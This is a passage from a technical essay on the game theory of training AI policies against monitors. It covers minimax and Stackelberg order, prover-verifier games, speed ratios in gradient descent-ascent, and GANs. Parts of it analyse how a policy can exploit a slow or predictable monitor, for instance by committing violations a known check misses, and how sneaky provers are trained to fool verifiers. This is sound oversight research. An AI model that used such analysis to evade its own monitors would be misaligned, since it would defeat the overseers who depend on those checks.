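This is a case of the minimax theorem. The max-min and the min-max are equal if each player's options form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the payoff is continuous, convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's. Probabilities meet these conditions because C is a straight-line function of p or q when the other is fixed. Neural network parameters usually don't meet them, so order can matter even in a zero-sum loop. Most classifiers also give the same output the same score every time, so a monitor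 of this kind makes a definite choice unless its operators add randomness, for example by drawing one of several checks for each output. Without that randomness, the monitor and the policy may keep cycling between the two violations.

Randomising helps a leader only if the follower sees the probabilities but not which option was drawn. A policy that knew which check was running would commit the other violation. Likewise, a monitor that could tell A from B before choosing its check would catch every violation.

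### When leading is an advantage

In a general-sum game, a player can gain by leading even when both players randomise. Suppose the policy can commit a violation or behave well. It gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 from a detected one and gets 0 for behaving well. The monitor loses 1 for each check and 4 for each undetected violation, while a detected violation does no harm.

The policy gains from violations only if the monitor checks less than half the time. The monitor gains from checking only if violations occur more than a quarter of the time. A monitor that leads therefore checks slightly more than half the time to deter violations, while a policy that leads keeps its violation rate just under a quarter so that the monitor has no reason to check.

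| Order | Violation rate | Check rate | Policy's gain | Monitor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor leads | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Nash equilibrium | ¼ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Policy leads | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | 1 |

The monitor does best when it leads, because a known check rate deters every violation. But this lasts only if the monitor does not react. Once violations stopped, a fast monitor would stop checking to reduce its loss, and the violations would return.

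### When both sides prefer a fast monitor

Zrnic and her co-authors study cases of strategic classification in which both sides are better off if the policy leads. In strategic classification, people change the data they present to get a favourable decision. A loan applicant might open several credit cards to raise a credit score, for example. Here the lender's model is the monitor, and the applicants together are the policy. Earlier work assumed that people respond instantly to each new model, which makes the model the leader. Zrnic and her co-authors instead let both sides learn, and let the model's operator choose how often to update it.

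They divide time into epochs, each with one update by the slower side followed by n updates by the faster side. A "proactive" operator updates the model less often than people adapt, and a "reactive" one updates it more often.

The method analysed for the proactive case needs no derivatives. The operator shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction, keeps the shifted model in place for an epoch, then measures its loss. People have adapted by then, so the measured loss includes their response. As n grows, the model's average excess loss over the monitor-led equilibrium after T epochs is at most of order √d · T^(−1/4), where d is the number of parameters. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many epochs, and the bound grows with √d, which makes the method unattractive for large networks.

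In the reactive case, the model can use ordinary gradient descent, as long as it reaches its best response within each epoch. If people learn well enough that their long-run average loss is no higher than that of the best fixed choice, given how the model reacts, then both sides' average losses approach those at the equilibrium led by the people. Update frequency alone can therefore determine which side leads.

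These results require the loss to meet certain conditions, such as the leading model's loss being convex after people have responded. They also assume that n goes to infinity, except in the proactive case, where a fixed n is enough if people's loss is curved enough and people start each epoch from where they ended the last. If they started afresh each time, their tracking error would not shrink from epoch to epoch, and the extra loss would grow in proportion to T.

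Their linear regression example shows the preference for a fast monitor most clearly. A model predicts an outcome from several features, and people can shift their features a distance of up to B to raise the prediction without changing the true outcome. Suppose the vector of true coefficients has length 1 and B = 2.

If the model leads, its weights are fixed while people adapt, so people shift by the full distance of 2. The model must allow for this in advance by shrinking its weights to a fifth of their true size. People then raise their predictions by 0.4, and the model's avoidable loss is also 0.4.

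If the people lead, the model reduces its weights in response to their shift. A shift of size m in the most useful direction then raises the prediction by m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1 because the weights shrink too much beyond that point. People therefore stop at 1 and raise their predictions by 0.5, while the model's avoidable loss falls to 0.25. Both sides do better than when the model leads, and there is less manipulation. When B is 1 or less, the two orders give the same result.

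For logistic regression, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when the people lead. In simulations of 50,000 epochs with B = 2, both sides were strictly better off when 10% or 50% of the cases were positive, but not when 90% were. With B = 1, it made no difference which side led.

The case for a fast monitor therefore assumes that the policy learns to hold back because the monitor will react, and that the monitor's loss includes only prediction error. Developers usually also care about what the policy does, and Zrnic and colleagues caution that the effects on the people involved are not yet well understood.

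### When the monitor should commit first

The theory of prover–verifier games gives the opposite recommendation. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a trusted but limited monitor, the verifier, with a more capable policy, the prover. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and gains when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The goal is a protocol that is complete, meaning some prover can convince the verifier whenever the correct answer is "yes", and sound, meaning no prover can do so when the correct answer is "no".

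Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play, which vary in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players see the question. A verifier that sees the question before choosing its strategy can commit to the correct answer and ignore the prover, so the interesting cases are those where the verifier chooses before seeing the question.

If the prover leads, the verifier learns to extract whatever information the messages contain. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", so informative messages hurt the prover on every question whose answer is "no". Suppose half the answers are "yes" and informative messages let the verifier reach 99% confidence in the correct answer. The prover's average loss is then about (0.01 + 4.6)/2, or 2.3. With uninformative messages, the verifier can only give "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss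 is about 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, an outcome Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best response is then to supply a valid proof whenever one exists. An equilibrium of this kind is provably both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. When both choose at once, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are useless. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise, neither gains by changing alone.

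Anil and colleagues assume a prover that always sends the same message for a given question and a verifier that mixes fixed decision rules. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the guarantee can fail without these restrictions. They construct a problem that has a valid protocol but for which a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

### Prover–verifier games with language models

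*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to models that write solutions to mathematics problems. The prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Completeness now means that the helpful prover is always correct and convincing. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same class could write.

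They prove that a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for both properties. It ensures soundness because a perfect verifier would have zero loss, so a leading verifier must also reach zero loss once the provers have responded. If it still accepted some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover's best response would be to write that solution, and the verifier's loss would not be zero. The theorem assumes the provers can use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions, but real language models are neither deterministic nor that flexible.

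In practice, Kirchner and colleagues train the two models in turn. In each round, they first train the verifier on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles with reinforcement learning. Both models restart from their original parameters in the next round, so only the collected solutions carry over.

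The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Separate attacks confirmed that the verifiers had become more robust. After the first round, no attack fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three attacks still fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fifth round. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

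The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged those from later rounds faster and more accurately. However, the prover solved fewer problems than one trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other.

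To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee train a solver for correctness and then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier-led equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol with a faithful translator, meaning one that always preserves the solver's answer.

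In Kim and Lee's experiment, the translator preserved 99.8% of the answers, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for an ordinary prover–verifier game. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the tasks because, as they note, the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

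### A fast monitor or a committed one

According to tracking theory, the monitor should be fast, because its error shrinks as τ grows. But a large τ also makes the policy the leader, and the guarantees of prover–verifier games hold only when the monitor leads. Following that advice literally therefore moves the game towards the order of play in which the prover's messages become useless.

The conflict is smaller in practice, partly because few policies anticipate the monitor's reaction. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues used the same learning rate for both models but updated the verifier five times per prover update, so the pair behaved roughly as if τ were 5. The prover and verifier found a reliable protocol instead of flooding the zone. Both used ordinary gradients, which treat the other model as fixed and therefore seek a Nash equilibrium. Gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium would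 often have required too much computation.

Since a Nash equilibrium might be useless, Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. In a second experiment, the verifier had to judge the colour of a plus sign in an image but could look only at the part the prover pointed to. Every "yes" from the frozen verifier was still correct after the prover's extra training, and 99% were correct when an optimiser adjusted the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero in both tests.

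A frozen monitor needs to be sound, meaning accurate on whatever any policy of the current policy's class could produce. Low tracking error doesn't ensure this, because a monitor at h(θ) need only be accurate on what the policy produces now. Speed helps a monitor track the current policy, and broad training data help make it sound. The training rounds of Kirchner and colleagues combine the two to some extent, since each verifier trains on the mistakes of all earlier provers before it commits, although it doesn't anticipate the next one. In their main runs, a round ended once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones, so each verifier stayed in place only until the prover learned to exploit it.

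### Choosing the faster player when the order is fixed

In some systems the order of play is part of the design, and developers choose the learning rates to match it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train two policies. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower tries to write an answer that a preference model will rate higher. Because the follower first sees the leader's actual answer, the leader gains nothing by randomising, just as a monitor in the two-violation game would gain nothing from it if the policy knew which check was running.

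One approach makes the follower the faster learner. The follower's task is relatively stable, since it only has to improve on an answer it can see, and a follower that adapts quickly gives the leader more consistent feedback. The choice also draws on the success of two-speed learning in actor-critic methods and GANs. Because the leader and follower share one network, the ratio of their speeds is the weight on the follower's part of the loss relative to the leader's.

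Making this ratio too large worsened results in tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased the preference model's rating of the follower against the original model from 78.4% to 80.6%, but reduced the leader's from 76.1% to 72.3%. Raising it to 10 lowered both, to 78.3% and 71.0%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a ratio of 1 gave the highest ratings, but the model had learned to answer every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. Pásztor and colleagues used a ratio of 5 for their larger models as well.

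*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, October 2026), a successor, uses the same leader-follower structure to look for a monitor's mistakes. The follower writes an alternative answer that makes five preference models disagree as much as possible, and the leader tries to write answers that leave little room for disagreement. Training raised the share of high-disagreement comparisons from 10.0% to 33.7%. High-disagreement comparisons where the five models' average preference was also wrong, according to a language model used as the reference judge, rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all comparisons.

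Formenti and colleagues also make the follower faster, and they show the effect in a simplified version with a finite list of answers. The follower's best response to each answer does not depend on how often the leader gives it, so the follower has a fixed target. The leader estimates the cost of each answer from the current follower, and the error in that estimate is proportional to the follower's distance from its best response. A faster follower therefore makes the leader's estimates accurate sooner.

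Here, a player's speed is its learning rate multiplied by the strength of the penalty that keeps it close to its starting policy. If the follower's speed is greater than the leader's and no more than 1, both players converge to the unique Stackelberg equilibrium, and the bound on each one's error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The simplest bound on the leader's error contains the factor κ/(κ − 1), where κ is the follower's speed divided by the leader's. This factor is 11 at κ = 1.1, 2 at κ = 2 and 1.25 at κ = 5, so for a given leader speed, increasing κ beyond 5 improves the bound very little.

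With real language models, training was often unstable and very sensitive to the learning rates. Starting with a small learning rate and gradually raising it, the usual remedy, did not solve the problem. Formenti and colleagues therefore also raised the ratio of the two learning rates gradually from 1, so that the follower became the faster learner only as training got under way.

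## How large the speed ratio must be

Formenti and colleagues raised the speed ratio gradually from 1, which leaves open how high it has to go. For zero-sum games there is a precise answer near a rest point. It depends on the second derivatives of a single function f(θ, φ), which the policy minimises and the monitor maximises. (In the notation of the earlier sections, J and L both equal −f.) Gradient descent-ascent, or GDA, moves each learner along its own slope of f:

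dθ/dt = −∂f/∂θ

dφ/dt = τ · ∂f/∂φ

Suppose for now that each learner has one parameter. At a rest point, let a = ∂²f/∂θ² be the policy's curvature, b = ∂²f/∂θ∂φ the coupling between the learners, and μ = −∂²f/∂φ² the monitor's curvature. If μ is positive, f has a peak in the monitor's direction, and the monitor returns to it after a small push. The Jacobian has rows (−a, −b) and (τb, −τμ), so its diagonal sum and determinant are

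S = −a − τμ

D = τ(aμ + b²)

As in the toy system, the rest point is stable exactly when S is negative and D is positive. Three small games show how changing τ can affect S and D.

### A monitor without curvature

In the bilinear game, f = θφ. Here θ and φ can again stand for the use of a shortcut and the penalty for it. Both curvatures are zero and b = 1. The Jacobian has rows (0, −1) and (τ, 0), which gives S = 0, D = τ and

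λ = ±i√τ

The eigenvalues have zero real part at any speed ratio, so the pair neither converges nor diverges. It circles the rest point along a path on which τθ² + φ² stays constant. The monitor keeps raising the penalty while θ is positive. The penalty peaks when θ returns to zero, then pushes θ below zero, which starts the other half of the cycle. A faster monitor only shortens the cycle, which lasts 2π/√τ. Borkar's theorem does not apply here because a monitor facing a fixed positive θ would raise its penalty forever instead of settling.

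With finite steps the pair diverges. Let η be the policy's learning rate, so that the monitor's is τη. If both learners update simultaneously from the old values,

θ ← θ − ηφ

φ ← φ + τηθ

then multiplying out shows that each step makes τθ² + φ² larger by the factor 1 + τη². The distance from the rest point, measured as the square root of that quantity, grows by √(1 + τη²) per step. At η = 0.1 and τ = 1 this is 0.5% per step, and the distance doubles in about 139 steps. At τ = 4 it doubles in about 35, so a faster monitor makes matters worse. Smaller steps delay the divergence. If the steps shrink so quickly that their squares have a finite sum, the growth eventually stops, but the pair keeps circling at whatever distance it has reached.

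### A monitor with curvature

A penalty on large values of φ gives the monitor some curvature. In the damped game,

f = θφ − (μ/2)φ²

The Jacobian has rows (0, −1) and (τ, −τμ), so S = −τμ, D = τ and

λ = ½ (−τμ ± √(τ²μ² − 4τ))

For any positive τ, S is negative and D is positive, so the pair converges. When τ is below 4/μ², the square root is imaginary and the pair oscillates as it converges. This threshold is 16 for μ = 0.5 and 400 for μ = 0.1.

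Going beyond that ratio slows convergence. With μ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.97i at τ = 1, and each swing is about 20% as high as the one a full cycle earlier. At τ = 16 both eigenvalues equal −4. At τ = 64 they are −2.1 and −29.9, and the smaller rate approaches 2 as τ grows further. By then the monitor stays close to h(θ) = θ/μ, so the policy descends f(θ, h(θ)) = θ²/(2μ) at its own learning rate.

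Finite steps work against the damping. While the pair oscillates, each simultaneous step multiplies its squared distance, averaged over a cycle, by

1 − τη(μ − η)

The curvature contributes −τημ, and the finite step contributes the same +τη² as in the bilinear game. The policy's learning rate must therefore stay below μ for the distance to shrink. At η = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the distance halves about every 34 steps at τ = 1 and every 8 steps at τ = 4. Without curvature, it doubled every 139 steps at τ = 1 and every 35 steps at τ = 4.

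If the monitor's task does not supply the curvature, a developer can add it by penalizing the monitor's weights or, in GANs, the discriminator's gradients. But if the monitor's best weights are not zero, a weight penalty moves the rest point away from the most accurate monitor.

### A policy that gains by leaving

In the runaway game,

f = −θ²/2 + θφ − φ²/4

With φ fixed at zero, f falls whichever way θ moves, so this rest point, like the toy system's, is not a Nash equilibrium. Here a = −1, b = 1 and μ = ½. The Jacobian has rows (1, −1) and (τ, −τ/2), which gives S = 1 − τ/2, D = τ/2 and

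λ = ½ (1 − τ/2 ± √(τ²/4 − 3τ + 1))

The determinant is positive at every ratio, but S is negative only when τ is above 2. The square root is real when τ is below about 0.34 or above about 11.7, and of these two ranges only the upper one is stable.

| Speed ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 and 0.70 | Divergence without swings |
| 1 | 0.25 ± 0.66i | Widening swings |
| 2 | ±i | Persistent cycles |
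| 4 | −0.50 ± 1.32i | Damped oscillation |
| 12 | −2 and −3 | Smooth convergence |
| 100 | −1.04 and −47.96 | Smooth but slower convergence |

For a given θ, the monitor settles at φ = 2θ, where f(θ, 2θ) = θ²/2. This is smallest at θ = 0, so moving away from θ = 0 benefits the policy only while the monitor lags behind, and a fast monitor shortens that period.

The general formulas show why speed has such different effects in the three games. In S, the speed ratio appears only as a multiplier of μ, and it does not affect the sign of D at all. Speed therefore helps only through the monitor's own curvature. The bilinear game has none, so there is nothing for τ to multiply. When μ is positive and D has the right sign, the condition for stability is

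τ > −a/μ

The required speed ratio is the strength of the policy's tendency to run away divided by the strength of the monitor's pull towards its best response. The toy system in the first section corresponds to f = −θ²/2 + 2θφ − φ²/2. Both strengths equal 1 in that system, which is why it converged only at ratios above 1.

The monitor's curvature, μ, can also be too strong. If μ is above 1 in the runaway game, with a = −1 and b = 1 as before, then aμ + b² is negative and no speed ratio gives stability. The monitor's best response, θ/μ, is then too weak to outweigh the policy's gain from moving away from the equilibrium. A heavy weight penalty on the monitor raises μ, so it can stop an oscillation but also let the policy move away.

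### Thresholds for models with many parameters

With many parameters, a, b and μ become matrices, but the same two conditions apply to the rest point. The monitor must have positive curvature in every direction of φ, and the policy's objective against a settled monitor, f(θ, h(θ)), must curve upwards in every direction of θ. A rest point that meets both conditions is a strict local minmax point, which is a local Stackelberg equilibrium with the policy as leader.

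*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves that every strict local minmax point becomes stable under GDA as the speed ratio τ goes to infinity. The only other rest points that might remain stable are those where the monitor's curvature is zero in some direction, as in the bilinear game. The paper also proves that no fixed ratio is large enough for every function. In the runaway game, for example, the threshold is 1/μ for μ between 0 and 1. A monitor with μ = 0.01 needs a ratio above 100, and the threshold grows without limit as μ approaches 0.

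The policy's best choice as leader may not be a rest point. In an example by Jin and colleagues, f = 0.2θφ − cos φ, and the policy does best at θ = 0. The monitor then has two equally good responses, φ = π and φ = −π. They push the policy in opposite directions, so gradient updates never bring the pair to rest at the policy's best choice, however fast the monitor is.

For any particular strict local minmax point, a finite ratio is enough. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a rest point without zero curvatures has a threshold τ*, above which it is always stable, if and only if it is a strict local minmax point. Any other such rest point that is stable at equal speeds becomes unstable above some finite ratio. One of their examples contains a mirror image of the runaway game, which after rescaling is

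f = θ²/2 + θφ + φ²/4

Here the monitor rests at a local minimum of the function it is meant to maximise. The pair is still stable at every ratio below 2, because the policy reacts quickly enough to cancel the monitor's moves. Above 2, the monitor moves away from the minimum. Raising the ratio can therefore destabilise a loop that was stable, which may be an improvement if the monitor had settled at its worst response.

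In zero-sum games, unlike in general-sum ones, strict local Nash equilibria are stable at any speed ratio, however many parameters the learners have. This is because the learners' coupling terms cancel in the rate of change of τ|θ|² + |φ|², leaving only the two curvature terms, which both make this quantity decrease near such an equilibrium.

Fiez and Ratliff also show how to calculate τ*. It is the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives of f, or zero if there is no such eigenvalue. The number of rows in the matrix is the product of the two models' parameter counts, so two models with a million parameters each give a matrix with a trillion rows. The calculation also requires knowing the rest point in advance. In practice, developers can use the theorem to establish that a threshold exists but not to find its value.

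A simpler bound uses the monitor's condition number, κ = L/μ. Here μ is the monitor's smallest curvature in any direction, and L is an upper limit on the size of all the second derivatives. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that a ratio of 2κ or more guarantees convergence near any strict local minmax point, given suitable step sizes. The 2 is a convenience, and any constant above 1 would do. They also construct, for every κ of at least 2, a game that fails to converge at any ratio up to κ, whatever the step size:

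f = −(L/2)θ² + Lθφ − (μ/2)φ²

With L = 1 and μ = ½, this is the runaway game, and κ = 2 is the threshold calculated above.

This requirement is for the worst case. Li and colleagues also trained GANs on standard image sets with equal learning rates and obtained good images. κ does not measure whether the policy gains by leaving. A large neural monitor usually has directions in which its loss is almost flat, which makes κ very large. A flat direction is harmless if it has no effect on the policy. It is dangerous when the policy can influence it and benefits while the monitor lags.

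### The price of a large ratio

The monitor's updates overshoot if its learning rate exceeds about 1/L. Once the monitor reaches that limit, raising the speed ratio τ further requires slowing the policy down. Li and colleagues set the monitor's step to 1/(4L) and the policy's to 1/(4τL), and find that the training time for a given accuracy grows in proportion to τ. An earlier guarantee required a ratio of order κ², or roughly 10,000 when κ = 100. Training at that ratio would take about 50 times as long as at a ratio of 200.

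The runaway game shows both sides of the trade-off. In the following figures the monitor's step stays at 0.25.

| Speed ratio τ | Policy's learning rate | Steps for a deviation to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 110 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 15 |
| 12 | 0.021 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 266 |

Just above the threshold, the pair converges slowly because the damping barely exceeds the growth. At τ = 100 it converges smoothly, but the policy takes such small steps that convergence takes more than twice as long as at τ = 2.5. Finite steps also raise the threshold from 2 to 2.25. In this game a sensible ratio is about four to six times the threshold. These results don't include noise, which is a separate reason not to make the monitor too fast.

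### Far from the rest point

These thresholds come from eigenvalues, so they don't guarantee that a loop starting far from the rest point will approach it. In ordinary minimisation, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is enough to guarantee convergence from a distant start. It requires the squared slope at every point to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the value there and the best value. A learner whose objective meets this condition can't stall at a false optimum, and it would always reach its best response if the other learner were frozen.

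Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, proves that this is not enough for two learners at equal speeds. The counterexample is a smooth function on a square, with one parameter per learner, a single rest point and PŁ conditions on both sides. Near the rest point,

f = (γ/2)θ² + θφ − (γ/2)φ², with γ ≈ 0.253

At τ = 1 the eigenvalues are −γ ± i, so small deviations spiral inwards. Further out, Mourrat chooses f so that a certain measure of distance stays constant along the flow, and a pair that starts there circles forever. The same can happen when f is strongly convex in one variable, meaning that its upward curvature never falls below some positive level.

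A developer who measured the second derivatives at the rest point would find a strict Nash equilibrium that is stable at every speed ratio, but would not detect the cycles around it. Their size would depend on where training began. Timescale separation does help in this case. Other researchers have proved that, with enough separation, modified versions of the flow converge under the same PŁ conditions.

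Mourrat's result concerns smooth curves. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) extends the idea to finite steps and works out how large the speed ratio must be for a global guarantee. Only the monitor has to satisfy a PŁ condition, and κ is now L divided by the constant in that condition. For any ratio below a certain constant times κ², Ha constructs a game in which GDA never gets near a rest point, even with exact gradients, whether the updates are simultaneous or alternating.

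The construction starts from a bilinear game, in which the monitor and policy circle when they learn at equal speeds. Giving the monitor curvature would damp this rotation, so Ha adds more monitor parameters and a term that cancels the damping along the circle. The monitor can reduce this term to zero at its best response, so the policy's objective against a settled monitor remains a simple bowl. Nearby paths converge to the cycle, making it a true limit cycle, whereas Mourrat's cycles lie side by side and don't attract nearby paths. Stretching the monitor's coordinates then turns a cycle at equal speeds into one at ratio τ but lowers the PŁ constant only by a factor of about √τ, so the required ratio grows with the square of κ.

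For κ = 100, a local guarantee requires a ratio of about 100, and a global guarantee requires one on the order of 10,000. Raising the ratio further only slows training, because the number of steps grows with the ratio. Even at the best fixed ratio, the number of steps required because of noisy gradients grows as κ⁴. Smoothed alternating GDA, which keeps the policy near a slowly moving average of its past values, reduces this to about κ². Ha concludes that tuning the ratio alone cannot achieve this reduction. The proof assumes that the ratio is fixed and step sizes never increase, so it doesn't cover a ratio that rises during training, like that of Formenti and colleagues.

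A different kind of limit applies at every speed ratio. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose parameters must stay inside a box. In this setting, a first-order Nash equilibrium is a point where neither learner has a slope to follow without leaving the box. The paper constructs a zero-sum game with three parameters per learner and a quadratic f, in which these equilibria form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. In this game, no continuous, deterministic learning rule that stays put at every equilibrium can make the whole set a stable attractor for all starting points. Such a rule would have to press the solid box onto the loop while holding the loop in place, which is impossible for the same reason that a drumhead can't be pressed onto its rim without tearing. The result covers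 GDA, momentum and the look-ahead methods described below.

This barrier has limited practical force, because the guarantee it rules out is very demanding. A continuous rule also cannot map a connected box onto a set in two separate pieces, so the guarantee already fails for any game with two separate equilibria. Soleymani and colleagues exclude from their result rules that converge to one selected equilibrium and rules with randomness, which includes training on random batches. A loop can still settle from almost every starting point, but in such games a developer cannot have a single measure of progress that falls at every step until the pair reaches an equilibrium.

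Some neural games do have a global guarantee. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) considers pairs of two-layer networks in which each learner's own loss is strongly convex in its outputs and the outputs of the two interact bilinearly. The difficulty comes only from how the outputs depend on the weights. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights, alternating GDA very probably comes as close to a Nash equilibrium as desired. The proof bounds the total distance the weights travel and so shows that they never reach a region where the networks respond poorly to training. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so doubling the data requires networks eight times as wide. The theorem is therefore less useful as a guide to building such loops than as evidence that they can behave well.

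### Damping rotation without more speed

Several changes to the update rule damp the rotation that defeats GDA in the bilinear game. The simplest is to alternate, so that the monitor responds to the policy's new value instead of its old one:

θ ← θ − ηφ

φ ← φ + τηθ, using the new θ

Alternating the updates removes the growth caused by finite steps in the bilinear game. The update preserves areas in the plane of θ and φ, and as long as τη² is below 4, the pair circles without spiralling outwards or converging. In the damped game, alternating changes the factor for the squared distance from 1 − τη(μ − η) to 1 − τημ. With μ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and τ = 1, simultaneous updates make no progress, while alternating updates reduce the distance by about 13% per step.

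Most developers also train with alternating updates, although *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) points out that theorists have mostly analysed simultaneous updates because they are simpler. In *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider functions that curve upwards in θ and downwards in φ everywhere. They prove that, starting near the rest point, alternating updates converge to it at almost the best possible rate, while simultaneous updates are much slower.

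Extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, makes both learners look ahead. They take a trial step, compute the slopes at the trial point, then return and use those slopes for the real step. In the bilinear game the monitor's real step becomes

φ ← φ + τη(θ − ηφ)

This is the update of a monitor with curvature η, so looking ahead supplies the damping that the function lacks. The policy gains a similar pull towards zero. At η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the distance from the rest point halves about every 139 steps, whereas GDA doubled it in the same number of steps. At τ = 4, it halves about every 35 steps. With this rule, a faster monitor helps even in the bilinear game, but each step requires two gradient calculations per learner.

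Optimism, which goes back to Leonid Popov in 1980, avoids the second calculation. Each learner moves along twice the current slope minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing the next slope by assuming the latest change will repeat. At η = 0.1 and τ = 1, the distance halves about every 137 steps. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, optimism helped simultaneous updates but not alternating ones.

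Momentum adds a fraction of a learner's last movement to its next one. This speeds up ordinary minimisation but causes divergence in the bilinear game. On a circular path, the last movement points slightly outwards compared with the current direction, so adding part of it pushes the pair outwards. Negative momentum subtracts part of the last movement, which pulls the pair inwards. With simultaneous updates, this pull is too weak to overcome the growth from finite steps, so negative momentum works in the bilinear game only when the learners alternate.

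*Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) gives the first proof that negative momentum converges from any starting point whenever f is smooth, convex in θ and concave in φ. Both learners use a learning rate of 1/(5L) and subtract half of their last movement. In the bilinear game, where L = 1, the distance to the equilibrium halves about every 116 steps. Extragradient with the same learning rate of 0.2 takes about 35 steps, or 70 gradient calculations per learner. When f is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in φ, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, which is optimal for methods that use only gradients. With simultaneous updates, the number of steps for negative momentum grows at least as fast as κ^1.5, which is about ten times as many at κ = 100, ignoring constants.

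These methods damp rotation, but they don't stop a policy from leaving the equilibrium when it gains by doing so. In the runaway game with η = 0.1 and τ = 1, deviations grow by about 2.7% per step under simultaneous GDA and 2.4% under extragradient. Li and colleagues prove that extragradient converges near a strict local minmax point when the speed ratio is at least 2κ, but leave open whether a lower ratio would be enough.

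The monitor needs less of a speed advantage when the policy anticipates its reaction. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) let the leader (here, the policy) follow the slope of f(θ, h(θ)), estimated at the current φ, instead of treating φ as fixed. In the runaway game, the terms containing φ cancel and the policy's equation becomes dθ/dt = −θ. The eigenvalues are −1 and −τ/2, so the rest point is stable without oscillation at every speed ratio. The rule requires the monitor's second derivatives and divides by its curvature, so it is undefined in the bilinear game and unreliable when the monitor's loss is nearly flat. For nonlinear games, the paper's convergence proof still assumes that the follower (the monitor) learns faster.

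Turning the game into a minimisation problem removes the need to tune a ratio. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) adds to f a penalty for how much the monitor could still gain by moving, after subtracting a term that grows with the distance moved. The penalty is zero exactly where the monitor's slope is zero. Both learners then descend the same combined function, so they cannot cycle. The number of gradient calculations grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance. The method does not require a PŁ condition. Apart from some boundedness conditions, it is enough that wherever the monitor's slope is zero, its curvature is not zero in any direction.

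However, the penalty method finds rest points of every kind, including those where the monitor is at a local minimum of f. In an example by Dong and colleagues, f is 0 at one such point, while the monitor's best response to the same policy would raise it to 12.5. GDA with a sufficiently fast monitor would leave such a point if the minimum is strict, but the penalty method can stop there.

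## What the instability of GAN training teaches

Most practical experience with gradient descent-ascent comes from GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell these samples from real ones. The generator corresponds to the policy θ and the discriminator to the monitor φ.

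Each round of training first updates the discriminator to better separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones, then updates the generator so that its images look more real to the discriminator. *Image Generation Models* (2026) points out that the generator is never updated directly from real images. It learns about them only from gradients passed back through the discriminator, so the two networks have to improve at a similar pace. The original training procedure took k discriminator steps for each generator step.

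For a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives a sample x the following probability of being real:

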